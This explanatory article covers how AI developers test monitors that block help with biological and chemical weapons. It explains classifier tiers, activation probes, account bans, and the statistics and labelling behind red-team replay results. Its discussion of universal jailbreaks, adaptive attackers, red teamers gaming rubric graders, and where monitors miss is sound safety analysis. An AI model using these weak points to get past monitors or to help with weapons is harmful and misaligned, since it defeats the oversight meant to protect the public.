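# How Monitors for Biological and Chemical Misuse Are Tested Against Red-Team Conversations

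## What does a biological and chemical misuse monitor do?

A biological and chemical misuse monitor is an automated system that reads people's conversations with an AI language model and blocks help with biological or chemical weapons. It is separate from the model that writes the answers. It can withhold an answer and flag the user's account for human review. The AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both use such monitors. To test a monitor, a company hires experts to try to get dangerous help from the model, which is called red teaming, and counts how many of their conversations the monitor catches.

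### The harm

OpenAI grades its models under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. A model rates as High in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. The first release that OpenAI treated as High was ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and runs code on its own, in July 2025. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards, explains that this was a precaution, although the company had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. The rating is now routine. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, both from November 2026, also have it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

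OpenAI is concerned about two kinds of users. The first is a novice with no training in biology who might use the model for ongoing expert help while trying to make or acquire a known agent. The second already has the training and wants to work faster or solve a problem that is blocking progress. OpenAI and outside biosecurity specialists mapped the steps that either user would have to complete and marked some as critical. A step is critical if failing at it would severely delay attackers or make them give up, many types of attackers have to complete it, and an AI model could substantially help with it.

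The mapping also suggested that an attacker would have to use the model repeatedly over weeks or months. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls this a hypothesis, rightly, because nobody has a sample of real attacks to check it against. OpenAI still relies on it heavily. For example, the company worries more about a steady supply of bad answers than about a single one, and it counts account bans as part of the defence.

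### Why not rely on the model to refuse?

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to refuse all help with weaponization and never to give detailed, usable instructions on dual-use topics, which serve both legitimate science and weapons. It then tested the trained model without a monitor. The model responded safely to 87.9% of difficult prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and to 96.9% of a filtered set of risky prompts resembling ordinary traffic. It therefore failed on roughly one in eight of the difficult prompts, which is a high rate even for prompts chosen for their difficulty. OpenAI treats the remaining cases in each set as the share that its other safeguards must handle.

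Dual use also makes refusal difficult. A student and someone planning harm could ask the same question about how a virus spreads between cells, in the same words. OpenAI argued in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that a choice between answering fully and refusing outright suits such questions badly, because a general answer can be harmless when a detailed one is not. It therefore trained the model to judge its own output and keep its answers general enough to be safe. This helps, but it leaves the decision with the model that the attacker is talking to.

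Refusals also change from one version to the next. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on a fixed set of high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and its successor GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. The low figure overstates Sol's weakness, because other AI models wrote the prompts specifically to beat earlier GPT models. The high figure probably reflects more than memorisation, since half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training. Still, the improvement did not carry over fully to the next model. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that examines models before release, tested an early variant of that model with its biological classifiers switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the variant rarely refused anything on one biosecurity benchmark. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which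 refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused the task all along. This is a strong case for a separate monitor, though it rests on a single benchmark.

A second layer of protection helps most when it fails on different conversations from the first. Suppose refusals fail in one dangerous conversation out of ten, and the monitor also misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, one dangerous conversation in a hundred gets past both, but if both fail on the same conversations, one in ten still gets through and the monitor has added nothing. For this reason, OpenAI trains its models' refusals separately from its classifiers.

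A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to give help its safeguards should prevent. Many jailbreaks work on one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works on most dangerous questions in a field, so the attacker doesn't have to find a new method each time. An attacker with months of questions ahead would most want this kind, so developers concentrate their testing on it.

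### One message, two tiers

Suppose a user of ChatGPT agent writes that an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing and asks what to change. Under the design that OpenAI described in July 2025, a small, fast model called a topical classifier first checks whether the message is about biology. Messages about other topics, such as holiday plans or spreadsheet formulas, are not checked further. The virus question is about biology, so it goes to a second model, the reasoning monitor.

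The reasoning monitor is itself a language model, of the kind that works through a problem in text before giving a verdict. Its task is to place the content in a taxonomy of biological threats that OpenAI drew up from its map of an attacker's steps. Three categories matter most:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Help that OpenAI associates with real weapons work and that is unlikely to have any legitimate use |
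| High-risk dual use | Help that would materially advance someone in designing, altering, producing or deploying a self-replicating biological agent, including for vaccines or medicines |
| Low-risk dual use | General explanations and overviews that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work |

The category determines whether the user sees the answer. If ChatGPT agent replies with a textbook account of why such experiments are hard, the reply is low-risk dual use and goes through. If it diagnoses the fault and gives specific corrections, the reply is high-risk dual use and the monitor blocks it. The monitor classifies the answer by its content, even though the user may well be a vaccine researcher. Blocking a great deal of legitimate science is a known consequence of the taxonomy.

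Some of those researchers could still get help through a trusted access programme that OpenAI planned alongside the agent. Vetted customers would get detailed answers to dual-use questions that are withheld from other users, but answers about weaponization would stay blocked.

The two models run more than once per message. They scan what the user writes, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer, across all of the agent's traffic. An agent that reads web pages can pick up dangerous material the user never typed, and a check on the user's words alone would miss it.

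Why have the topical classifier at all? Cost is the obvious reason, since running a reasoning model over every request for a birthday poem would be slow and expensive. The drawback is that the reasoning monitor never sees what the topical classifier lets go. For a single scan the shares multiply:

share caught overall = share passed up × share of those that the reasoning monitor catches

If the classifier passes 95% of the dangerous content to the reasoning monitor, and the monitor catches 90% of what it receives, the pair catches 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Repeated scans give the system more chances to catch dangerous content, so the rate for a whole conversation may be higher. OpenAI set its classifier to flag at least 95% of biology content and accepted that it would also flag plenty of unrelated chat. This tradeoff is sensible because a false alarm at this stage only uses some computing time.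 The reasoning monitor still has to find something wrong before the system withholds an answer.

### Monitors that work while the answer forms

If a monitor checks only finished answers, users must either wait for the check or read text that may have to be withdrawn. When OpenAI first offered a High-rated model to outside software developers, it allowed itself to either withhold answers from flagged users until the check was complete, or run the monitor during generation and interrupt the answer.

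Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes two classifiers, one for users' messages and one for the model's output, both trained from a written set of rules about what is and is not acceptable. The output classifier gives a new harm score at every token (a word or piece of a word), so the system can stop an answer mid-sentence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaced the pair with "exchange classifiers", which judge an answer together with the question that prompted it.

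Another kind of monitor reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it produces as it works. Certain patterns in these numbers tend to accompany certain kinds of content. In July 2026 OpenAI added classifiers that read these patterns in GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper Terra model. When a pattern suggests that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content. If the check confirms the harm, generation stops. Otherwise, the text resumes. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune new classifiers for each one. A monitor that reads text is easier to move to a new model.

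The GPT-5.6 design still has two tiers. Its topical classifiers, some of which use activations, look for cybersecurity content as well as biology and chemistry. If any classifier raises a flag, the conversation goes to the reasoning monitor. OpenAI kept this design for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

### Behind the monitor, the account

In addition to blocking answers in real time, OpenAI scans conversations for signs that a user is trying to build a biological threat, first with automated systems and then with human reviewers who have expertise in the field. Reviewers can ban the user and watch for banned people returning under other accounts. In extreme cases, the company may notify the police. OpenAI claims that when a dangerous answer gets past the real-time block, reviewers will find the user before the misuse leads to severe harm.

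A simple calculation shows why that is plausible. If an attacker needs ten separate dangerous answers from a system that blocks nine attempts in ten, they will need a hundred attempts on average, about ninety of which will be blocked and recorded on the account. But this assumes that each attempt is independent. If the attacker has a universal jailbreak that works nearly every time, they need little more than ten attempts, and the record will show very few blocks.

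OpenAI tested its enforcement system by running two days of red-team traffic through it. Every red teamer active in that time was queued for high-risk human review, and OpenAI staff banned their accounts. Because the red teamers' job was to misbehave as much as possible, the result is better evidence of how the system handles blatant misusers than occasional ones.

### Four measures and a threshold

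A monitor can go wrong in two ways. It can miss a harmful conversation (a false negative) or flag a harmless one (a false positive). Take an invented test with 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 90 out of 135, or 67%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate. In this test, the monitor flags only 5% of harmless conversations, but a third of its flags are wrong because there are nine times as many harmless conversations as harmful ones.

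F1 folds recall and precision into one number:

F1 = 2 × (precision × recall) / (precision + recall)

The F1 score for the table is 0.77. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. A monitor that flagged all 1,000 conversations would have perfect recall and 10% precision. Its F1 would be 0.18, while an ordinary average of the two would be 0.55.

These figures describe a monitor at one setting. Most classifiers give each conversation a score, say between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags those that score above a threshold the developer picks. Changing the threshold changes the figures, even though the classifier stays the same. Suppose that lowering it in the invented test makes the monitor flag 97 harmful conversations and 180 harmless ones. Recall rises to 97%, but precision drops to 35% and the false-positive rate rises to 20%. Raising the threshold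 might leave 70 harmful and 9 harmless conversations flagged, for a recall of 70%, a precision of 89% and a false-positive rate of 1%.

F1 is a poor guide to which setting to choose. The strict threshold scores 0.78, slightly better than the original's 0.77, even though it misses 30 dangerous conversations and the original misses 10. F1 gives a missed weapons conversation the same weight as a harmless one that is wrongly blocked, such as a student's question about yeast. Hardly anyone running such a monitor would weigh the two errors equally, and OpenAI states that it favours recall over precision and will sometimes block safe uses as a result.

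A reasoning monitor that returns a category instead of a score has no threshold to adjust. Developers can instead adjust it by rewording the written policy, especially the sentences that separate high-risk from low-risk dual use. This changes the rates of both false positives and false negatives, as moving a threshold would.

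## What does it mean that a monitor caught 98.7% of red-team conversations?

In April 2025 OpenAI released the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini with a new monitor for biological and chemical risk. The models' system card describes the monitor's test in a single paragraph (OpenAI, 2025). Red teamers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated which of these the monitor would have blocked. The monitor missed four, so its recall was 305 out of 309, or 98.7%.

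The test is short partly because OpenAI's rules didn't require one. OpenAI explained that both models were below the High threshold, so they did not trigger the formal report on safeguards that its Preparedness Framework otherwise requires. Still, the paragraph gives both the number of conversations and the number of misses, so anyone can check how well the evidence supports the 98.7%. Reporting both counts is unusual. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, APIsec Research Labs, 2026) presents a preliminary review of nine safety disclosures, which found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator.

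### Replaying a saved conversation

OpenAI's test is a replay test: the monitor reads conversations that have already taken place, and the tester counts how many it would have blocked. OpenAI didn't describe how it ran this particular campaign, but its usual procedure is public. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, set out how the company recruits outside experts and turns their findings into tests it can repeat. Put together with the system card, the steps are roughly these:

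1. The company chooses the red teamers, the version of the model they will use and the risks they should look for.
2. The red teamers talk to the model. They record what they find, usually as whole conversations or as pairs of prompts and answers, with a rating of the risk and a note on the reasons for it.
3. Someone decides which conversations count as unsafe. For o3 and o4-mini, the red teamers' own flags settled this.
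4. The company runs the monitor over the saved text and applies its blocking rule to the monitor's verdicts.
5. It counts the unsafe conversations that the rule would have let through.

Only the monitor is new in step 4. The red teamer's messages, the model's answers and the labels all stay the same, so the test is easy to repeat and nobody has to produce new dangerous material. This also makes it good for comparing monitors. If a company runs two monitors over the same 309 conversations and one misses four while the other misses twenty, the gap can't come from differences in the red teamers' skill.

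But a fixed transcript also produces some odd results. Suppose a conversation has ten exchanges and the model first gives dangerous help in the fourth. If the monitor blocks that answer, the conversation counts as caught, but the six saved exchanges after it could not have happened as written, because a real user would have seen the block and tried something else or given up. If the monitor misses the fourth answer and blocks only the ninth, a tester who counts whole conversations may still record a catch, even though the user has already read several dangerous answers. OpenAI didn't publish how its simulation treated late catches, so some of the 305 catches could be late ones.

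The model's answers in red-team transcripts also become outdated. Ahmad and colleagues warn that models and products change often after a red-teaming campaign, so its findings may no longer fit the updated system. If a new model phrases its dangerous answers differently, or gives more detailed ones, the old transcripts are a poor guide to what a monitor that reads answers will encounter.

Finally, OpenAI simulated the blocking logic instead of testing the running service. Replaying conversations this way can't show whether the monitor is too slow to stop an answer in time, or whether an engineer forgot to connect it to one of the company's products.

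### 98.7% of what?

The figure is a conditional one:

recall in this test = share of conversations the monitor would block, among those that red teamers had flagged as unsafe

The 98.7% figure covers only the 309 conversations that red teamers thought were dangerous, not all attempts to get dangerous help or all dangerous conversations. The 309 leave out any dangerous conversation that a red teamer thought was harmless, and they may include harmless ones that a red teamer thought were dangerous.

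Some press coverage omitted the condition. The day after the release, Gülen (2025) wrote in *OpenAI adds threat filter to its smartest models* that "the models declined to respond to risky prompts 98.7% of the time". The 98.7% is how often a separate monitor would have stepped in after the model had failed. The models declined nothing in the simulation, because their answers were already on file. On the natural reading of the card, a model had given unsafe help in all 309 conversations, which is why the red teamers flagged them.

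Gülen also wrote that the thousand hours of red teaming were used to develop the monitor, whereas OpenAI described the conversations as a way to evaluate it. A monitor trained on the same conversations it is tested on could score well because it had learned them, and its score would then be a poor predictor of how it performs on new ones.

We can't tell from this test how often the models themselves refused, because OpenAI didn't publish the number of conversations in which the red teamers failed to get unsafe help. If they held 1,000 conversations in all, the models gave unsafe help in 31% of them, and 0.4% got past both the models and the monitor. If they held 10,000, those shares fall to 3% and 0.04%, but the monitor's recall is still 98.7%.

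The hours the red teamers worked may not show how long it would take to get past both the model's refusals and the monitor. They produced one unsafe conversation for every 3.2 hours of work and one that the monitor missed for every 250 hours. OpenAI only simulated the blocking afterwards, which suggests that the monitor was not active during the campaign. If so, the red teamers spent their time trying to get past the model's refusals and none of it trying to get past the monitor. The four misses were then accidental, and someone trying to produce one might need much less time, or much more.

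OpenAI called the 309 conversations a "challenging set". The model failed to refuse in every one, but it's less clear that they were difficult for the monitor. A red teamer who has talked a model into answering has no reason to disguise the answer, and a plainly dangerous answer is the easiest kind for a monitor to recognise. But experts may ask for help that only another expert would recognise as dangerous, which would make the set harder than ordinary misuse. The published figures don't show which effect is larger.

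OpenAI also gave no false-positive rate for the monitor, and a monitor that blocked every conversation would have scored 100%. Kaur similarly argues that a red-team attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models can't be used to identify them if it also succeeds against 90% of safe models.

OpenAI knew how to report both sides. Three weeks earlier it had published a replay test of the safeguards on GPT-4o's image generator, which included the reasoning monitor that the o3 monitor resembles. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the company turned thousands of red-team conversations into an automated test and scored the safeguards twice. One score was for avoiding output that broke the rules, and the other for not refusing requests that the rules allowed:

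| Safeguards active | Avoided unsafe output | Avoided wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking of prompts and images | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| The same, plus the chat model's refusals | 97.1% | 85.6% |

Adding the model's refusals raised the safety score by 1.6 points but lowered the score for legitimate use by 8.5 points. Anyone shown only the safety scores would think that adding refusals was simply better. The 98.7% for o3 and o4-mini is also a safety score, and it comes without a matching score for legitimate use.

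### How much of the figure is luck?

The 309 conversations are a sample. If the same red teamers had worked for another thousand hours, they would have produced different conversations, and the monitor might have missed two of them, or nine. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Over many repeated tests, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

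The exact version, called the Clopper-Pearson interval, contains the true miss rates that are compatible with four misses in 309 red-team conversations. The upper limit is 3.3%. A monitor with that miss rate would miss about ten of the 309 on average, and would miss four or fewer only about one time in forty. The lower limit is 0.35%. A monitor with that miss rate would miss about one on average, and would miss four or more only about one time in forty. In terms of recall, the interval runs from 96.7% to 99.6%.

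A range of three percentage points means that in 10,000 conversations of the same kind, the monitor could miss as few as 35 or as many as 330. The upper figure is more than nine times the lower one, and the number of misses is what matters for this kind of harm.

Most people would reach for a simpler formula, which takes the recall p and the number of conversations n and gives

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

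and an interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of p. Here the standard error is 0.64 percentage points and the interval runs from 97.4% to 99.97%, which is too optimistic at both ends. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. A bell curve is symmetrical, but a monitor with a recall of 98.7% has far more room to be worse than to be better. With one miss fewer, the top of the interval would have passed 100%. With no misses at all, the interval would have shrunk to nothing, as if 309 conversations could prove a monitor perfect.

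Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook formula on thousands of simulated small evaluations whose true values they knew. With 100 questions, its "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for OpenAI's test gives 96.7% to 99.5%. They consider the exact interval valid but usually wider than necessary. With OpenAI's 309 conversations, the Wilson and exact intervals hardly differ, and both have a lower end below the textbook formula's.

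OpenAI published no confidence interval for the monitor's 98.7%. It did publish 95% intervals for its capability tests of o3 and o4-mini, and warned that its method can make them too narrow when a pass rate is close to 0% or 100%. The monitor's score is also close to 100%, and OpenAI should have published an interval for it with the same warning.

Both 96.7% and 99.6% fall well short of the standard that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, set two months later. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) quotes him as saying that, for detecting such misuse, neither 99% "or even one in 100,000 performance is sufficient". A replay test could hardly show that a monitor meets such a standard. If a test finds no misses, the true miss rate could still be as high as about three divided by the number of conversations (at 95% confidence), so a perfect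 score on 309 would have left room for a miss rate of about 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 100,000 takes nearly 300,000 independent trials without a failure, according to Kaur's table. At the pace of OpenAI's campaign, red teamers would need about 970,000 hours, or nearly 500 years of full-time work for one person, to produce that many unsafe conversations.

### When 309 conversations count as fewer

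All of these intervals assume that the 309 conversations are independent, so that a miss in one doesn't change the chance of a miss in another. That assumption is almost certainly false. A thousand hours is twenty-five people working for one week, so the conversations probably had few authors, each with favourite topics and a style of asking. A red teamer who finds a method that works will use it again, and colleagues may borrow it. If the monitor has trouble with that method, it will have trouble with all the conversations that use it.

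Kaur takes this further for adaptive testing, arguing that an expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run only one trial. For a second independent trial, someone else has to start from scratch. That may be too strict for OpenAI's test, where the monitor judges each saved conversation as a separate text, but the 309 conversations may still amount to fewer than 309 independent trials.

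Survey statisticians have a standard correction for samples that come in groups, called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of conversations in a group, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different groups) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent conversations that would provide as much information.

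Suppose that fifteen red teamers wrote the 309 conversations, about 21 each, and that ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 20 × 0.1, or 3, so the effective sample is 309 / 3, or 103 conversations. Two thirds of the apparent evidence has gone, although the results within each group are only slightly alike. The effect grows quickly with ρ:

| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample | Rough lower end for recall |
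|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 309 | 97% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 155 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 103 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 44 | 90% |
| 1 | 21 | 15 | 77% |

In the last row, the monitor catches either all or none of a red teamer's conversations, so the test amounts to fifteen observations. The right-hand column comes from putting the effective sample size into the Wilson formula. Kaur cautions that this is only a rule of thumb, since the formulas are meant for a count of real, independent trials, and an effective sample size is usually not even a whole number. The proper method is to model the grouping directly, which requires knowing who wrote each conversation. OpenAI has that information and could do the calculation in an afternoon.

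Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which row is realistic, but other AI tests suggest a wide range. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on three question sets, with and without allowing for groups of related questions. On a reading test called DROP, which asks many questions about the same passage, the corrected error was 3.05 times the uncorrected one. The design effect is the square of that ratio, about 9, so each question counted as about a ninth of an independent one. On another reading test, RACE-H, the ratio was only 1.10. Red-team conversations by one author are probably less alike than questions about a single passage, but that is a guess. Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction still produced unreliable intervals when there was little data.

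The result also depends on what is counted. Kaur discusses an older result that looks almost the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic collected five responses from its Claude 2 model to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and found at least one harmful response to four of the prompts. Counting by prompt gives an exact interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Readers can't use the published numbers to calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is what a user would encounter. The same problem affects OpenAI's result if some conversations contain one dangerous answer and others contain a dozen.

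Grouping affects how to interpret the four misses as well as the width of the interval. If they came from four people asking about unrelated things, the monitor's errors are rare and scattered. If all four came from one method that appeared in only six conversations, the monitor's recall against that method is 33%, and its performance on the other 303 conversations would matter little to an attacker who knew the method. Overall recall is 98.7% in both cases, and OpenAI could have shown which one applied by adding a sentence about what the misses had in common, without describing the method.

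### The attacker who tries again

OpenAI said its simulation does not cover adaptive attacks, in which a blocked attacker tries a new strategy. The test replays conversations, so it doesn't show what an attacker would do after a block. In real use, an attacker who is refused learns that one wording failed and can try another. A monitor that stops 98.7% of single conversations can therefore stop a much smaller share of persistent people.

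For such attackers, OpenAI wrote that it relies on "additional human monitoring", meaning the account reviews and suspensions it outlined two months later in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. These measures suit someone who is blocked repeatedly, but they make the safety of the whole system depend on how quickly the reviewers act.

The o3 and o4-mini test didn't measure that second line of defence. OpenAI didn't report whether its reviewers would have noticed the people behind the four missed conversations, or how long it would have taken them. These cases are harder for reviewers because there is no block to investigate. They would need some other signal, such as a separate scan of the account or a clumsier attempt by the same person.

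## Who decides that a conversation was dangerous?

A company can't calculate a monitor's recall until somebody has decided which conversations were harmful. For o3 and o4-mini, the red teamers decided. Companies also ask biology experts to judge, score the answers against a rubric (a list of points that a dangerous answer would contain), or have another AI model do the grading. In one OpenAI campaign, the same batch of material contained 110 dangerous cases by one method and 16 by another.

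### Four ways to label a conversation

A red teamer's own flag is the easiest label to collect, because they know what they were trying to get and can mark on the spot whether they got it. But most people are generous when judging their own success, so a red teamer may flag a harmless conversation as dangerous. They may also miss a dangerous one, since a virologist may not notice a detail that would have worried a chemist.

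Labels from several experts should be more reliable, provided that the experts work separately before they compare notes. OpenAI tested ChatGPT agent's reasoning monitor on deliberately hard examples. Biology experts labelled each one by hand and "cross calibrated" the results. That presumably means they compared labels and settled their differences, but OpenAI doesn't explain the term or say how many experts took part or how often they agreed at first. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, developers should describe their human graders, how they recruited them and any training they gave. OpenAI wrote only one sentence on the subject, which falls well short of that standard.

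Rubrics replace an overall verdict with a score. In the red-teaming programme behind Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, AI models did nearly all of the work:

1. A model trained to be helpful but not to refuse answered each of ten target questions.
2. A model turned those answers into rubrics listing the key information they had in common.
3. A grading model scored each red teamer's answer against the rubric.
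4. Anthropic compared the score with the unguarded model's average, and counted the answer as a successful jailbreak if it earned at least half as many points.

Grading an answer as a percentage of an unguarded model's score is fast and repeatable, but the standard shifts when that model changes. Suppose an unguarded model scores 12 points on a rubric and a red teamer's answer scores 7. The answer counts as dangerous because it reaches 58% of the model's score. If next year's unguarded model scores 16 on the same rubric, an identical answer reaches only 44% and no longer counts, although it would help an attacker as much as before.

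Red-teamers also learn what a grader rewards. Anthropic found that the most severe reports mostly exploited the rubric grading rather than weaknesses in the classifiers. It believed many high-scoring answers were much less useful than an unguarded model's. It also conceded that its rubrics did not reliably separate harmless background knowledge from information someone could act on, so the count of dangerous answers could be too high or too low.

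### The stricter the standard, the shorter the list

Sixteen red teamers took part in OpenAI's expert campaign for ChatGPT agent. All had doctorates relevant to biosafety and had worked on earlier biosafety campaigns. They used a pre-release version of the product with early versions of the monitors in place. Each chose a rubric based on OpenAI's map of an attacker's steps and tried to score as high as possible on it. When red teamers thought that one or more of their conversations, taken together, were unsafe, they submitted those conversations with the rubric. OpenAI then scored the submissions with guidance from a subject expert.

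OpenAI reports that the red teamers made 179 submissions and called 110 of them unsafe. They considered the other 69 safe but worth a look, including 25 over-refusals, in which the model seemed too cautious about harmless biology. Only 16 of the 179 scored above OpenAI's internal threshold for biological risk. For some of these, OpenAI changed the product or its moderation, and for the rest it decided after a manual review that the content was allowed. It didn't publish how many fell into each group. The number of dangerous submissions is therefore 110 by the red teamers' judgment, 16 by OpenAI's threshold, and possibly fewer after its manual review.

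The drop was even steeper for GPT-5. OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biological fields to look for jailbreaks through its API, the interface that outside developers use. Half had substantial experience testing OpenAI's models this way, and OpenAI chose the others for their background in computational biology. Over ten days they spent about 380 hours testing, shared discoveries in a group chat to build on each other's work, and reported 46 possible jailbreaks, or one every eight hours. Most of the reports contained some content that broke OpenAI's rules, but OpenAI judged that only 3 held information specific and actionable enough to be of practical use in developing a weapon, or about one every 127 hours.

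OpenAI says its monitor would have blocked all three, a recall of 100%, but with a sample of three the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 29% to 100%. OpenAI didn't say how many of the other 43 the monitor would have blocked. A strict standard excludes trivial cases, but it can leave very few cases for testing a monitor.

The 98.7% recall figure comes from 309 conversations. If a stricter standard kept the same share of them as in the GPT-5 campaign, 3 in 46, about 20 would remain. The monitor's recall on those 20 would be 100% if they included none of its four misses, and 80% if they included all four. The higher figure is more likely if the misses were borderline answers, but OpenAI hasn't described them.

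Anthropic's results depend on the cut-off in the same way. Its red teamers submitted 113 reports. Nine succeeded on more than six of the ten questions when answers needed half the detail of an unguarded model's, but none succeeded on more than five when answers needed the same detail. For later campaigns, *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, each with at least half the unguarded model's score. An attack with five perfect answers therefore doesn't qualify, even though one that barely passes on six does. Anthropic paid red teamers a bonus for answers that reached 75%, but under the definition these count no more than answers at 50%.

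Zhu, Liu and Gu (2026), in *BioDisclose*, applied several standards to the same answers. They put 480 biomedical prompts to five AI systems and sorted the answers into four levels. The lowest level is a refusal. A "conceptual" answer gives general principles, a "detailed" one gives relevant materials, conditions or some of the steps, and an "executable" one gives a coherent procedure from start to finish. The table converts their percentages into the number of each system's 480 answers that reached each level:

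| System | Executable | Detailed or higher | Conceptual or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 19 | 307 | 312 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 236 | 273 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 176 | 203 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 103 | 127 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 | 44 | 74 |

GPT-5.6 Sol gave 103 dangerous answers if any "detailed" answer counts as dangerous, but 4 if only a full procedure counts. Qwen is the worst of the five models by the two lower standards, while DeepSeek is the worst by the highest. None of these standards requires the information to be correct, so a detailed answer that would fail in the laboratory counts the same as one that would work. OpenAI's test of practical usefulness for the GPT-5 reports presumably excludes answers that would fail.

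### How often do graders agree?

If experts nearly always gave the same labels, a company would only need to publish its standard, but figures on agreement are scarce in this field. OpenAI reported that people agreed with its automated fact-checker about 75% of the time, but gave no agreement figure for its biological labels.

The most useful evidence comes from Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a method for comparing the dangerous capabilities of AI models. Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 conversations for how well the model had resisted, and 50 answers for how harmful they were. They also sorted them into three verdicts, such as safe, borderline and unsafe. For the verdicts, the experts' kappa was 0.71 on the conversations and 0.68 on the answers. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

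kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.7 is respectable, but when dangerous conversations are rare, two experts can reach it and still disagree about many of them. Suppose two experts read 100 conversations, each calls 20 of them dangerous, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 68 by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Of the ten conversations they disagree on, each expert called five dangerous. That leaves 15 conversations that both experts called dangerous and 25 that at least one did, and a company could defend either number as its count.

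Some of the disagreement in the real test arose because one of the three experts habitually gave lower scores than the other two, by about 11 points out of 100 on the conversations and 9 on the answers. A company that relies on a single expert can't tell whether that expert tends to score lower than others would.

Zhu and colleagues report much higher agreement, with a kappa of 0.93 between two annotators who sorted 250 answers into the four levels. The annotators' task was probably easier, because they had a list of critical details for each scenario and marked which ones the answer disclosed. People can agree more easily on whether a text mentions a temperature than on whether it is dangerous.

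SecureBio used a different method to get clean labels. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 542 prompts, each labeled as one that models should refuse or one they should answer. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt had to reach consensus over three rounds of review. The drawback is that the test excludes prompts the experts can't agree on, though real users will still send them.

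AI graders do well when the question is simple. The three models on BioTIER's jury agreed on about 96% of the answers they graded, but they only had to decide whether an answer contained what the user had asked for. Judging the degree of danger is harder. Jin and colleagues compared their experts with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The model ranked the conversations in roughly the same order as the experts did (a correlation of 0.78), but its scores for resistance were 23.8 points higher on average, which made the tested models look safer than the experts judged them to be. This gap was widest for the conversations that the experts considered worst. GPT-4o mini also scored the harmfulness of answers 18.4 points higher than the experts did, which made the answers look more dangerous.

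Jin and colleagues use this grader only to rank models, which is sensible because using it to count the conversations below a fixed score would give a badly wrong total. A newer grader would probably do better, but a company should check it against experts before trusting it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes such a check, in which OpenAI compared o1-preview's grades of long answers about biological threats with those of a trusted biosecurity expert, then adjusted the rubric and the grader in response. The weakness of this check is that one expert's habits then shape every grade.

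### Why experts disagree about dual-use answers

Part of the disagreement is technical. OpenAI's category of high-risk dual use covers "meaningfully uplifting" help, so a labeller has to judge how much more an answer would help someone than a textbook would. An expert who carries out a procedure every week may see nothing new in the answer, while one who teaches beginners may recognise the step that beginners always get wrong.

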